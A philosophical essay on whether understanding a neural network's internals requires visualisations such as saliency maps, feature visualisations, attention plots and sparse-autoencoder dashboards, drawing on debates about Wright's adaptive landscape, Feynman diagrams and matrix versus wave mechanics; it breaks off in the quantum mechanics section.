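# Whether Understanding a Neural Network Requires Pictures of Its Internals

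## What the pictures of a network are, and what it would mean to need them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through many multiplications and additions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the constants in that arithmetic, adjusting them on examples until the outputs are good enough. The resulting program works, but nobody knows quite how. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out, and they make many pictures in the process, including heat maps over photographs, dreamlike synthetic images, webs of lines between words, and clouds of coloured dots. It is an open question whether such pictures are necessary for understanding the inside of a network or only make the work quicker. Philosophers have mostly debated the need for pictures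 in physics, biology and mathematics. The literature on neural networks is thin, but *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (Offert, 2017) addresses a closely related question.

### Layers of numbers

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), a review of the philosophical work on interpretability, describes the usual arrangement as an input layer, a series of hidden layers, and an output layer that provides the prediction. A typical unit multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total, commonly after replacing a negative total with zero. The number it passes on is its activation. A colour photograph enters the network as three numbers per pixel. A text enters as a row of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the network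 replaces each token with a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the original version, each list had 512 numbers, and each layer rewrote it.

Anyone who has a copy of the network can read all of these numbers. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out how strange it is that researchers know the weights exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can alter any activation at will, yet still do not understand the system. Beisbart and Räz attribute this to the number of interactions between units, which keeps people from matching the units' activity to anything they recognise in the data.

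So understanding a network has to involve more than having its numbers. A workable definition treats understanding as an ability. A person understands a network, or part of it, to the extent that she can explain why it produces its outputs, predict what it will do with new inputs, and intervene on it with the result she intended. Ayonrinde and Jaburi name much the same aims when they compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist who wants to understand, predict and perhaps steer the weather. Beisbart and Räz report that the philosopher Henk de Regt also ties understanding to abilities that go beyond knowing an explanation, such as anticipating what follows from a theory without working through the full derivation. A feeling of insight does not count as understanding on this definition, because someone can feel enlightened by a striking image and be no better at explaining, predicting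 or intervening.

### How researchers make the pictures

A saliency map colours each part of an input by its estimated influence on the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, arrived at theirs by way of a toy case. Suppose a classifier scored a photograph $I$ for the class "dog" by a plain weighted sum, $S(I) = w^T I + b$. The size of each weight in $w$ would then measure how much its pixel mattered. A real network's score is no weighted sum, but close to one particular photograph $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

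$$w = \frac{\partial S}{\partial I} \text{ at } I_0$$

Each entry of $w$ is the rate at which the dog score would change if one colour value of one pixel changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network, the routine used in training, computes all the entries. Simonyan and colleagues then drop the minus signs, keep the largest of the three entries for each pixel, and display the result as an image with the height and width of the photograph. This map therefore shows only how sensitive the score for one class is to small changes in one photograph.

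Feature visualisation puts derivatives to another use. Instead of starting from a photograph, the researcher synthesises an image that activates a chosen unit strongly. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the task as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,(a(x) - R(x))$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation of the unit for image $x$, and $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. The procedure usually begins with random noise. For every pixel the computer works out which small change would raise $a$ and lower $R$, moves all the pixels a little in that direction, and repeats, while the network's weights stay fixed.

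The penalty does much to make the picture recognisable. When researchers left it out and maximised the "bell pepper" unit of CaffeNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, they got fine-grained noise that the network classified as a bell pepper but no person would recognise as one. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckle. Simonyan and colleagues penalised the sum of the squared pixel values. Other researchers blur the image slightly at each step, jitter and rotate it between steps, or search over the 4,096-number input of a second network trained to generate realistic images.

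*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) places these recipes on a spectrum, from synthesis with no penalty to searching a dataset for real images that activate the unit. A real image can leave the cause of the activation unclear. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. Synthetic images can also mislead. One that Olah and colleagues made contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested a unit for the tops of dogs' heads. When they added a term to the formula that rewards several images for differing from one another, some of the new images had no eyes. The unit turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur, and also to a spoon of similar texture and colour. A commentary by Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that researchers adjust the recipe as well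 as the pixels, and keep the adjustments that make images more intelligible to people.

An attention plot displays a quantity that transformers compute anyway. A transformer updates the list of numbers at each token by drawing on the lists at other tokens, and for this purpose it derives from each list a query, a key and a value, which are shorter lists. The weight of one token in the update of another depends on the dot product of a query and a key: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, gives the weights for the token at position $i$ as

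$$\alpha_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_1}{\sqrt{d}}, \ldots, \frac{q_i \cdot k_N}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The softmax function raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A heat map shows them as three shaded cells, and Vig's tool shows them as three lines of different thickness between words. Each separate copy of this calculation is an attention head, and there are many: the language model BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, hence 384 patterns for every input. In one head of another model, GPT-2, Vig found a strong line from "She" to "nurse" and a stronger line from "He" to "doctor" than to "nurse", in two texts about a doctor and a nurse, and took this as a sign that the model may encode gender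 bias.

Projection plots show points from a space of many dimensions on a two-dimensional page. The activations of a 512-unit layer, for example, are points in 512 dimensions. The standard method is principal component analysis. The analyst first shifts the points so that their average is zero, then finds the direction $u_1$ along which they spread out most, which is the unit vector that maximises the sum of $(u_1 \cdot x)^2$ over all points $x$. The second direction, $u_2$, is the one with the greatest spread at right angles to $u_1$. The analyst plots each point at the coordinates $(u_1 \cdot x,\; u_2 \cdot x)$. The plot leaves out the other 510 directions, so two points that are far apart in the original space can land on the same spot. *AttentionViz* (2023), a tool that draws such plots for all 144 heads of a transformer side by side, also offers t-SNE and UMAP, which are designed to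 keep neighbouring points together and give the axes no fixed meaning. Offert argues that no one can see a space of many dimensions without some reduction of this kind.

The last kind of picture, the feature dashboard, is motivated by the fact that single units often respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They therefore looked instead for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally. A network often represents a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of units.

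A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. One half turns a list of activations $x$ into a list $f$ that is usually much longer, and the other half tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the sum of the squared error of the rebuilt list and a penalty on the total size of the entries in $f$. The penalty discourages using many entries at once, so only a small fraction of them are nonzero for any given input. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on eight billion lists of activations from a 512-unit layer and obtained between 512 and 131,072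 features, depending on the autoencoder's size. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports using the same method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and the equations in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) have essentially the same form.

No step in that procedure requires a picture. Researchers make the dashboard afterwards, to collect the evidence about one feature on a single page, such as the texts that activate it most, a histogram of its activations and its effects on the output. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a dashboard for a feature that activates on statistics from sporting events.

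### An image as input and an image as format

People call all of these displays "visual", but some are images only because the network takes images as input. An example of what activates a unit in an image classifier is an image, whereas for a speech recogniser it would be a sound, and for a language model it is a passage of text. In other displays, a picture is just the format someone has chosen for numbers or words that could be presented another way. For example, one GPT-2 head in Vig's paper links each word to the word before it, and that description conveys the pattern about as well as the plot does.

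The distinction limits what an argument for pictures can establish. If people cannot understand an image classifier without looking at images, that may be only because its inputs are images, and nothing would follow about language models. Some cases involve both kinds of picture. *AttentionViz* also covers a transformer that takes images as input, and uses plots as a format for showing its attention.

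Even when the input is an image, a saliency map can be used without anyone looking at it. Simonyan and colleagues passed their maps, as arrays of numbers, to a segmentation program, which used them to mark out the object in each photograph. In a 2013 competition for locating objects, this method had an error rate of 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, although their network had never been given any information about where objects were.

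*Visual Representation*, an encyclopedia entry by the philosopher Laura Perini, defines a visual representation as one in which some spatial relations among the marks stand for something about the subject. They may stand for other spatial relations, as when the arrangement of circles in a drawing of a molecule represents the arrangement of its atoms, or for something nonspatial, as when length on a time line represents duration. In text, by contrast, the sequence of characters is enough to determine the meaning, so a printer can change the typeface and column width without changing what the text means. Perini was writing about science in general, but her definition applies readily to pictures of networks.

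| Picture | Numbers behind it | What position stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map of a photograph | Derivative of a class score for each pixel | Position in that photograph |
| Feature visualisation | Colour values of a synthesised input | Position in a possible photograph |
| Attention plot | Softmax weights between tokens | A token's place in the text |
| Projection plot | Two or three coordinates for each point | Amount along a computed direction, or rough nearness with t-SNE and UMAP |
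| Feature dashboard | One feature's activations over many texts | Activation and frequency in the histogram; only word order in the text samples |

The last row counts slightly against treating dashboards as pictures. A passage with coloured marks under some words is still mostly text by Perini's test because, although the colour adds information, the order of the words is the only arrangement that matters.

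### Needed in what sense, and by whom

The claim that researchers need pictures can mean at least three things. One is that a picture is necessary in practice, meaning that the researchers would not have reached the understanding without it. For example, Vig's tool can show all of BERT's attention heads as thumbnails, and the heads that link one sentence to another have a recognizable cross-hatched shape. A researcher who spots them this way might never have found them in a hundred tables of decimals. She could write a short program to rank the heads by how much of their attention weight crosses from one sentence to the other, but she would first have to think of doing so.

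A picture is necessary for content when it carries something that the accompanying words and formulas leave out. Perini's entry reproduces an electron micrograph of the membranes inside a mitochondrion, a part of the cell. The image shows the exact curve of each membrane, which the caption does not give. Similarly, a feature visualisation captioned "dog fur" shows grain and colour that the caption leaves out. A list of pixel values would preserve these details just as well, so this sense of necessity compares a picture with the text actually printed beside it, not with every text that could have been printed.

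The strongest claim is that a picture is necessary in principle, meaning that no other representation could give any inquirer the same understanding. Suppose a set of activations lies on a circle. The claim would then imply that no inquirer, of whatever kind or training, could fully grasp this from the circle's equation. A single inquirer who did so would refute it, but would not refute the claim that a picture is necessary in practice, since other people might still have been unable to understand the activations without the plot.

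A picture is merely convenient when readers could reach the same understanding without it, but with more effort. In Perini's example, a reader can work out the time from the statement that a clock's big hand is on the eight and its small hand just below the ten, but most people would first imagine the clock face and then read it. A drawing appears to save them that step.

A picture can be indispensable to one reader and useless to another, so a claim that pictures are needed is incomplete unless it names the reader. Perini stresses that pictures, like sentences, have conventions that a reader must know. A novice who opens Vig's most detailed view sees bands of blue and orange without knowing that blue marks positive values and orange negative ones. An expert can notice in the same view that the queries of one GPT-2 head are nearly all alike, and infer that its attention hardly depends on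 what the text is about, though she could probably have inferred this from the numbers too. A blind researcher cannot use colours on a screen, but she can get the same weights as speech, as raised print or as a tone that rises with the value. An AI system that receives the activations directly does not need a colour scale, and would have to convert a picture of them back into an array of numbers.

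There are three main views on the role of pictures in understanding a network. The first is that at least some understanding of its internals depends on pictures, much as the philosopher Michael Ruse argued about a famous diagram in evolutionary biology. The second is that pictures are convenient, but a person could learn the same things more slowly from numbers, formulas or prose. The third is that pictures mislead, because the steps that make a network's internals visible also alter them, and viewers become more confident than they should be. A person can hold more than one of these views. Offert, for example, thinks that an intuitive grasp of a network depends on visualisation and that visualisation also hinders it.

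## The view that understanding needs pictures

*Are Pictures Really Necessary?* (Ruse, 1990) gives the most detailed argument that a science can need its pictures. It relies on a single example from evolutionary biology, the adaptive landscape that the geneticist Sewall Wright drew in 1932. Ruse was disputing an older school of philosophers, who held that science consists of statements, ideally arranged in a formal system, and that illustrations only help people who cannot manage without them.

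### A map of gene combinations

Wright's main paper on evolution, published in 1931, was mostly mathematics. He calculated what happens to a gene in a population, given the strength of selection, the mutation rate and the number of individuals. In a large population, a favoured gene tends to become established. In a small one, chance can remove a gene or spread it to every member, even against selection. Geneticists call this drift. Wright added some assumptions and arrived at the "shifting balance" theory, according to which a species evolves fastest when it consists of many local groups, each small enough for drift to matter but not so small that it dies out. In this theory, one group occasionally drifts into a particularly good combination of genes, which then spreads through the species.

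The next year Wright had to present the theory at a congress, under pressure to be brief and simple, so he dropped the mathematics and drew a map. It represented every possible combination of a species' genes as a point on a surface, with similar combinations close together. The height at each point stood for how well adapted an organism with that combination would be. Wright drew the surface with contour lines and marked its peaks and valleys. Selection drives a population up the nearest slope and keeps it on the peak it reaches, even if there is a higher peak across the valley. Drift can move a small group downhill, and from there selection may take it up the higher peak.

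Wright admitted that two dimensions were a very inadequate substitute. Five genes with two forms each give $2^5 = 32$ combinations, and a drawing showing their relations properly would need five dimensions, plus a sixth for height. For a species with 1,000 genes in ten forms each, he counted $10^{1000}$ combinations and 9,000 dimensions, nine for each gene. Critics have objected to the reduction ever since, but Ruse's argument does not require the map to be accurate.

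### What the biologists could and could not do

Many of the biologists who took up Wright's theory thought of it as a picture. Theodosius Dobzhansky heard the 1932 talk and used the landscape throughout his *Genetics and the Origin of Species* (1937), which Ruse ranks as perhaps the most important work on evolution since Darwin's. G. G. Simpson, a palaeontologist, could not work with genes, so he drew landscapes of bodily form instead and traced the evolution of horses across one. The picture was part of evolutionary thought in the sense that biologists thought about it. Ruse's imagined opponent, whom he calls the traditionalist, accepts this but asks whether they had to.

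Ruse argues that some biologists did need the picture. Dobzhansky repeatedly admitted that he could not follow Wright's calculations, and the botanist G. L. Stebbins, who was also in the audience, was no better at mathematics, but both could follow Wright's picture of a landscape. Dobzhansky went on to study wild fruit flies for signs that separate populations had drifted apart without any adaptive reason. At first he thought he had found such signs, but later he found evidence against them. Ruse holds that Dobzhansky was reasoning from the picture at both stages, because he had no other way to reason about the theory.

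This is an argument that the landscape was necessary in practice, and there is good evidence that Dobzhansky could not have relied on the mathematics instead. The evidence that he could not have relied on prose is weaker. Wright's 1931 paper also explained the theory in words, and Ruse does not show that this explanation would have been insufficient. Dobzhansky's book describes the field of gene combinations in words before it mentions the map, then recommends the map as the simplest way to visualise the field, which sounds more like a convenience than a necessity.

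### What the map contained

The traditionalist next objects that the limits of particular people are irrelevant, since an abler scientist could have done the same work without the picture. Ruse doubts that philosophers may set scientists' abilities aside so easily, but he does so for the sake of argument and turns to what the landscape contained. Wright and his rival R. A. Fisher accepted the same mathematics, yet Fisher believed that selection in large populations drove evolution, while Wright believed that evolution required small groups and drift. The equations alone therefore cannot have been Wright's theory, and according to Ruse, the landscape expressed the part they left out.

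But words could express the theory too, since the 1931 paper stated it without a landscape, either as a drawing or as a figure of speech. Ruse has three replies, of uneven strength. He notes that Wright had already used the landscape in a letter to Fisher before the 1931 paper was published, and so may have had it in mind while working out the theory, though Ruse offers this only as a caution against sweeping claims. He also denies that the 1932 version was simply the 1931 version without the mathematics. The earlier paper is vague about why drifting should help, whereas the drawing shows each peak with other peaks within reach. If Wright had drawn a single peak on a plain, or peaks separated by uncrossable chasms, the theory would have looked much less plausible. Finally, Ruse grants that Wright might have put all this into words, but points out that he did not.

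That last reply is only partly right. In the text of the 1932 paper, Wright does state that there are enormous numbers of peaks, and that among many local races at least one has a good chance of coming under the influence of another peak. He is less clear about how far apart the peaks are, and if anything he suggests they are far apart, since he describes the favourable combinations as "widely separated". So the drawing conveyed a claim that the text lacked, that the peaks are near each other, and to that extent it was necessary for content. But a sentence could have conveyed the same claim, and Ruse's own paper contains such a sentence.

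Ruse puts more weight on what the map prompted people to think of next. When Dobzhansky redrew it in 1937, he grouped the peaks in clusters, as real mountains often are. Ruse thinks this introduced a new claim, that workable designs come in families, much as petrol and diesel engines resemble each other more than either resembles a steam engine. Dobzhansky never wrote the claim down. Ruse concludes that the landscape is open-ended, as literal statements are not, and that even in theory nobody could drop it "without loss of content".

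A traditionalist can agree that the map prompts new claims and still deny that a prompt is part of a theory. On this view, the map is a heuristic, an aid to finding hypotheses. Once someone has found the hypothesis about clusters, it enters the theory as a sentence, and the map is no longer needed. Ruse rejects this idea of what belongs to a science as too narrow. He asks by whose standard the best science has no pictures, when the work of Wright and Dobzhansky ranks so high by any ordinary standard. He also accepts that the map may mislead biologists, for instance by suggesting that there is always another peak nearby, but he replies that they can test the suggestion and redraw the map if it fails.

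This dispute is partly about the word "theory". For someone who wants to understand a thing, whether the picture belongs to the theory matters less than whether she would have had the idea without it, which is again a question of whether the picture is necessary in practice. Ruse says he has not shown that every theory needs pictures or that every scientific picture is essential. His example is a picture that expresses a metaphor, and he concludes only that some pictures of this kind are essential parts of some good science.

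### The landscape as a test bench

Wright's biographer, William Provine, had argued in 1986 that the map made no mathematical sense. Wright sometimes described a point on it as one combination of genes, and at other times as a whole population, located by how common each gene was. Provine held that single combinations give no smooth surface at all, that the two readings do not fit together, and that the map's value even as a heuristic was therefore doubtful. In a longer version of his paper, from 1996, Ruse replied that the points can blend into a surface like the dots in a printed photograph, and that averaging connects the readings:

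$$\bar{w} = \sum_g f_g\, w_g$$

Here $w_g$ is the fitness of combination $g$, $f_g$ is the share of the population that has it, and $\bar{w}$ is the average fitness of the population.

Skipper, in *The Heuristic Role of Sewall Wright's 1932 Adaptive Landscape Diagram* (2004), criticises both Ruse and Provine. He argues that Ruse's defence is inconclusive because Ruse never did the mathematics that would show the readings to be equivalent, and that Provine was wrong to doubt the map's heuristic value because biologists got results with it. Skipper mainly objects that both men treat the map as an illustration of a theory Wright already had. Ruse credits it with opening up fruitful research but does not explain how it did so.

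Skipper's own explanation is that Wright used the map to compare theories. The 1932 paper has six small panels, each showing a population on a patch of the same terrain under different conditions, such as more mutation or weaker selection, a changing environment, or close inbreeding. In each, Wright asks whether the population can get from its peak to a higher one. Only the population divided into local races succeeds, and the shifting balance theory describes that case. Skipper thinks Wright's terrain was wrong, which undermines this result. But critics then drew their own terrains, including one with a single peak and one full of holes, and ran the same kind of test on them.

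A computer program could run such a test without anyone looking at a map, by simulating each population and recording where it ends up. The philosopher Jonathan Kaplan recommends that biologists do this and abandon the landscape. Skipper and Dietrich (2012), in *Sewall Wright’s Adaptive Landscape*, reply that realistic models still require more computing power than is available, and that it is a mistake to hold a metaphor to the standards of a mathematical model. They accept that the landscape does not explain evolution as a mathematical model would, but defend it as a heuristic that has led to fruitful research and helps biologists judge how models of evolution behave. Skipper's account clarifies what the map did for Wright in 1932, but at most it supports the claim that a map is necessary in practice, and only until someone has a better way to run the comparison.

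### Diagrams that are false and still help

The physicist Richard Feynman published his diagrams in 1949 as an aid to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light interacts with charged particles. Straight lines stand for electrons and wavy lines for light, and they meet where the two interact. Physicists use the diagrams to keep track of long calculations, and many think this is their only use. The diagrams are false if taken as pictures, because they show particles on definite paths, which the theory rules out, and "virtual" particles, which physicists do not believe exist in any robust sense.

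Meynell (2018), in *Picturing Feynman Diagrams and the Epistemology of Understanding*, argues that Feynman diagrams are nonetheless pictures, and that physicists understood more because of this. She uses the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of depiction, which treats a picture as a prop in a game of make-believe. Viewers' shared conventions, habits and background knowledge determine what they should imagine. What they imagine need not exist, since people can tell from a drawing of Santa Claus whether he is happy.

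Feynman gave instructions for this sort of imagining, which would have been pointless if the diagrams were only bookkeeping. To explain how a positron (the electron's positively charged counterpart) can be an electron travelling backwards in time, he described a bombardier flying low over a road. The bombardier suddenly sees three roads, and when two of them join and vanish, he realises that he has been over one road with a long switchback. Meynell's best evidence comes from the 1950s, when physicists drew similar diagrams for mesons, particles involved in nuclear forces. They kept drawing them even though the rules of calculation did not work for mesons, so they must have been getting something from the diagrams other than a way of organising the sums.

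Meynell thinks they got an overall view of the subject and a sense of what would follow from what. She compares understanding to looking at a picture. The viewer takes in the whole at once, looks at the parts in whatever order suits her interests, and can judge how the scene would develop. In a letter, Feynman similarly described understanding as the ability to see some qualitative consequences of equations without solving them in detail. He also called a picture "certainly a convenience".

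Meynell allows for false pictures by distinguishing having an understanding of something from understanding it. A person has an understanding of a subject when she can form a coherent picture of it, relate its parts and draw out some consequences, without contradicting what she already knows. She understands the subject only if the picture is also right in the important respects. Meynell concedes that merely having an understanding is a modest achievement. It counts as a success only early in an inquiry, when the facts are not available and researchers hardly know how to look for them. She calls such flights of fancy necessary for progress at that stage.

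So Meynell's argument, too, concerns necessity in practice. Comparing understanding to looking does not show that one requires the other, and she allows the picture to be in the mind rather than on paper. She does not discuss neural networks, which only partly meet her conditions. They are unfamiliar, but the facts about their internals are unusually easy to get. A researcher who imagines a network assembling a dog out of ears and fur has an understanding of it in Meynell's sense, but to understand the network, the researcher still has to check whether it works that way.

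### Making expert understanding visible

Interpretability researchers came to a similar view through software design. Michael Nielsen's working notes, *Making invisible understanding visible* (2016), begin with an animated display of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. Nielsen watched it with his friend Chris Olah, later the lead author of *Feature Visualization*. Both were astonished because the display showed aspects of the transform that they had long understood but had never seen made visible.

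Nielsen argues that people who know a piece of mathematics very well develop ways of thinking about it that no textbook notation captures. He quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who suspected that much of his colleagues' thinking went unspoken. One of them, Andy Gleason, told Thurston that he pictured the elements of a group (a set with a rule for combining its members) moving into circular formations, and that he would never say this to students. If experts think this way, a course made of definitions and proofs leaves out part of what they understand, and a good display could convey it.

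The example fits poorly with the view that understanding needs pictures, because Nielsen and Olah understood the transform before they saw the display. Nielsen does write that he had not thought of it the way the display showed it, but their astonishment may have been only a feeling of insight. The notes make a better case about learners, who might grasp in an afternoon what had taken the experts years, but they report no test of whether anyone did.

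In a later essay, *Thought as a Technology*, Nielsen (2016) makes a bolder claim by comparing computer interfaces to language. A child picks up words from outside and then thinks with them, and Nielsen believes that people can absorb a well-made interface in the same way. If he is right, someone who had absorbed a picture could have thoughts she could not have had before, as well as reach the same conclusions faster. The claim is still about what people like us need, and it leaves open whether another notation could do as well.

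### The *Distill* programme

A journal for these ideas, *Distill*, launched in March 2017. Google (2017) announced it as a publication that would use interactive diagrams to help people understand machine learning. In his own launch note, also titled *Distill*, Nielsen (2017) hoped for articles that would let readers work directly with the models under discussion.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues made the journal's fullest case for pictures of networks in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). They worked with GoogLeNet, an image classifier. A hidden layer applies the same detectors at every position in the photograph, so its activations form a block of numbers with two dimensions for position and one for the detector. A large activation in detector 215, for example, means nothing to a reader by itself. So they replaced each detector's index with its feature visualisation, sorted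 these images by the size of the activation, and called the result a semantic dictionary. For a photograph of a Labrador, a reader can see where a floppy-ear detector is active, and further displays give an estimate of how much it contributed to the label.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues argue that labelling a detector with words such as "floppy ear" loses information. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy and how long the ears are and in what surrounds them. Some things that people recognise at once have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun strikes rippling water. A network may also learn abstractions that no human language has a word for.

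This argument is about content, and it is stronger as a case against short captions than as a case for pictures in particular. The same article observes that the natural symbols for a network trained on audio would be audio clips. Its recommendation is therefore to show examples in the medium of the network's input, which for an image classifier means images. The article also concedes that the work could "in principle" have gone ahead without semantic dictionaries, though it would have been unclear what the results meant. The calculations therefore did not need the dictionaries in principle, and the remaining claim is that the researchers needed them to make sense of the results.

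Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay in the same journal, compared pictures of networks to the microscope. According to the essay, microscopes languished for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery was qualitative and involved no measurement or statistical test, but it gave biology a new kind of object to study. *Zoom In* suggests that pictures of networks may similarly draw attention to single units and the connections between them. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Hooke's lenses gave him observations that nobody could have had without them, whereas a network's weights and activations were already available without the pictures.

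Their work on curve detectors gives a better idea of what the pictures contributed. These are units in InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) that seem to respond to curved edges at particular angles, and *Zoom In* gives seven arguments that they really do. Two of them depend on looking at images. When the researchers synthesise an input to activate such a unit, they get curves, and the photographs that activate it most also contain curves at the expected angle. The others lean much less on anyone's eyes:

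- The researchers generated artificial curves of known angle and curvature, and measured the unit's response to each.
- They rotated images step by step, and found that as one unit fell silent the unit for the next angle took over.
- They read the weights coming into the unit, which amount to a method for detecting curves out of smaller curves.
- They checked which later units use the output, and found detectors for circles and spirals.
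- They set the weights by hand according to their own account of the method, and the result behaved much like the original.

Rebuilding the detector by hand is the most demanding of the seven tests, because it shows that the researchers can intervene and get what they intended. They could have scored this test with numbers alone. It is harder to say whether they would have known what to build without having seen the curves, and *Zoom In* does not try to answer that question.

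Interpretability researchers have since argued for looking at a network's internals on grounds that don't depend on anything special about images. A 2024 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the internals of language models, accepts that mature sciences have good reasons to rely on summary statistics. In a young field, it argues, people do not yet know which statistics to compute, and a number can easily mean something other than they think or hide the structure they are looking for. A researcher in that position does better to look at the detail, and a picture is one way to show her a lot of it. Anthropic's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), the company's notice of the essay, also describes qualitative work as more central to interpretability than researchers are used to in other fields. This supports the view that pictures are necessary in practice, but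 only until someone knows which quantity matters, because a program can then compute it for every unit in the network.

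## The view that pictures are a convenient tool

The philosopher of physics Henk de Regt (2014) argues in *Visualization as a tool for understanding* that visualisation is an effective way to reach scientific understanding but is not necessary for it. On this view, a picture is a tool that people need only until they find another method. De Regt's cases come from physics, where a theory usually has a few equations at its core, so they apply only partly to neural networks.

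### Understanding as a skill

The Victorian physicist Lord Kelvin thought that people understand a subject in physics if they can make a mechanical model of it. Quantum theory later ruled out such models for much of physics, and physicists had to ask what other kind of understanding they could have. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner conclude in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* that standards of understanding vary between periods and disciplines. They describe understanding as a relation between a theory, a phenomenon and a person. A theory can explain a phenomenon even if a given person cannot follow the explanation, but she understands the phenomenon through the theory only if she can use the theory.

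De Haro and de Regt (2018), in *A precipice below which lies absurdity?*, illustrate this with a student asked why the planet is warming. He may answer "because of the greenhouse effect" and know only the name of the cause. He understands the warming if he can apply what he knows and see what follows in particular cases. Professional physicists need similar skills. The equations of quantum mechanics do not by themselves describe a real hydrogen atom, so physicists have to build a model of it, and they learn through training and practice which simplifications to make.

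De Regt defines the intelligibility of a theory as the value that scientists attribute to the qualities that make it easier to use. By his test, a theory is intelligible to particular scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, someone who can tell without solving an equation that a longer pendulum swings more slowly meets the test for that small part of mechanics. To understand a phenomenon, scientists need both an intelligible theory and an explanation that agrees with the evidence and does not contradict itself.

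Calculating a neural network's output exactly means running the network, which is easy but explains nothing. A researcher's account of the network would pass the test if she could predict roughly how the network would respond to a new input, or what would happen if she switched off a unit. A picture, a formula or a paragraph of prose might let her do this, if she knew how to use it. The value of a picture therefore depends on its user's skills. Dobzhansky could draw consequences from Wright's landscape but not from the equations, whereas Wright could use either.

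Critics have found the test both too narrow and too easy. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of de Regt's 2017 book, points out that the test gives only a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it may be intelligible in some other way. *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* raises the opposite worry, that by de Regt's standard physicists seem to understand quantum mechanics already, although Feynman said that nobody does. De Regt could reply that physicists can use the theory well and still disagree about what it implies about reality. That disagreement has no close parallel for a network, since nobody disputes what its weights and activations are.

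### Waves against matrices

De Regt's main case is a dispute that began in 1925, when Werner Heisenberg published a theory of the atom that offered no picture of one. In earlier models, electrons circled the nucleus on definite paths. Heisenberg instead related quantities that physicists could observe, such as the frequencies and intensities of the light an atom emits. Max Born and Pascual Jordan recognised his calculations as the algebra of matrices, which are tables of numbers with their own rule for multiplication. Under that rule the order of the factors can matter. The matrices for momentum, $p$, and position, $q$, obey

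$$pq - qp = \frac{h}{2\pi i}$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant, a very small fixed number, and $i$ is the square root of minus one. With ordinary numbers the left side would be zero.

Physicists in Niels Bohr's circle in Copenhagen welcomed matrix mechanics, but most others ignored it. De Haro and de Regt say that the lack of a picture was an important reason, because it made the theory hard to apply to new problems. Even the light from hydrogen, the simplest atom, was extremely complicated to explain. They accept that physicists could, at least for a time, solve fewer problems without the picture, which suggests that a picture can be very useful even if it is only a convenience.

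Erwin Schrödinger published wave mechanics, a rival to Heisenberg's theory, in 1926. It represented the atom by a wave and accounted for hydrogen quite easily. MacTutor's *Wave versus matrix mechanics* quotes him as saying that he had felt "discouraged not to say repelled" by Heisenberg's difficult algebra and by the lack of visualisability. He also argued that people cannot change their habit of thinking in space and time, and that "what we cannot comprehend within it we cannot understand at all". According to IQOQI Vienna's *Schrödinger's Letter to Eddington*, he did not believe that the pictures represented anything real, and valued them for practical reasons.

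In a letter of June 1926 quoted by the historian Arthur Miller, Heisenberg called Schrödinger's remarks on visualisability "trash" and said that the theory's great accomplishment was the calculation of matrix elements, the entries in the tables.

Most physicists preferred Schrödinger's wave theory, and de Regt attributes this to their skills. Werner and Farrelly (2019) point out in *Uncertainty from Heisenberg to Today* that physicists of the time had long used wave equations to study fluids and electromagnetism but knew very little about matrices. Schrödinger's theory therefore offered both a picture and familiar mathematics, so its success does not show how much the picture contributed. The two theories also differed in more than whether they offered a picture. Muller (1997) argues in *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics* that they were not yet equivalent in 1926, either mathematically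 or in what they predicted.

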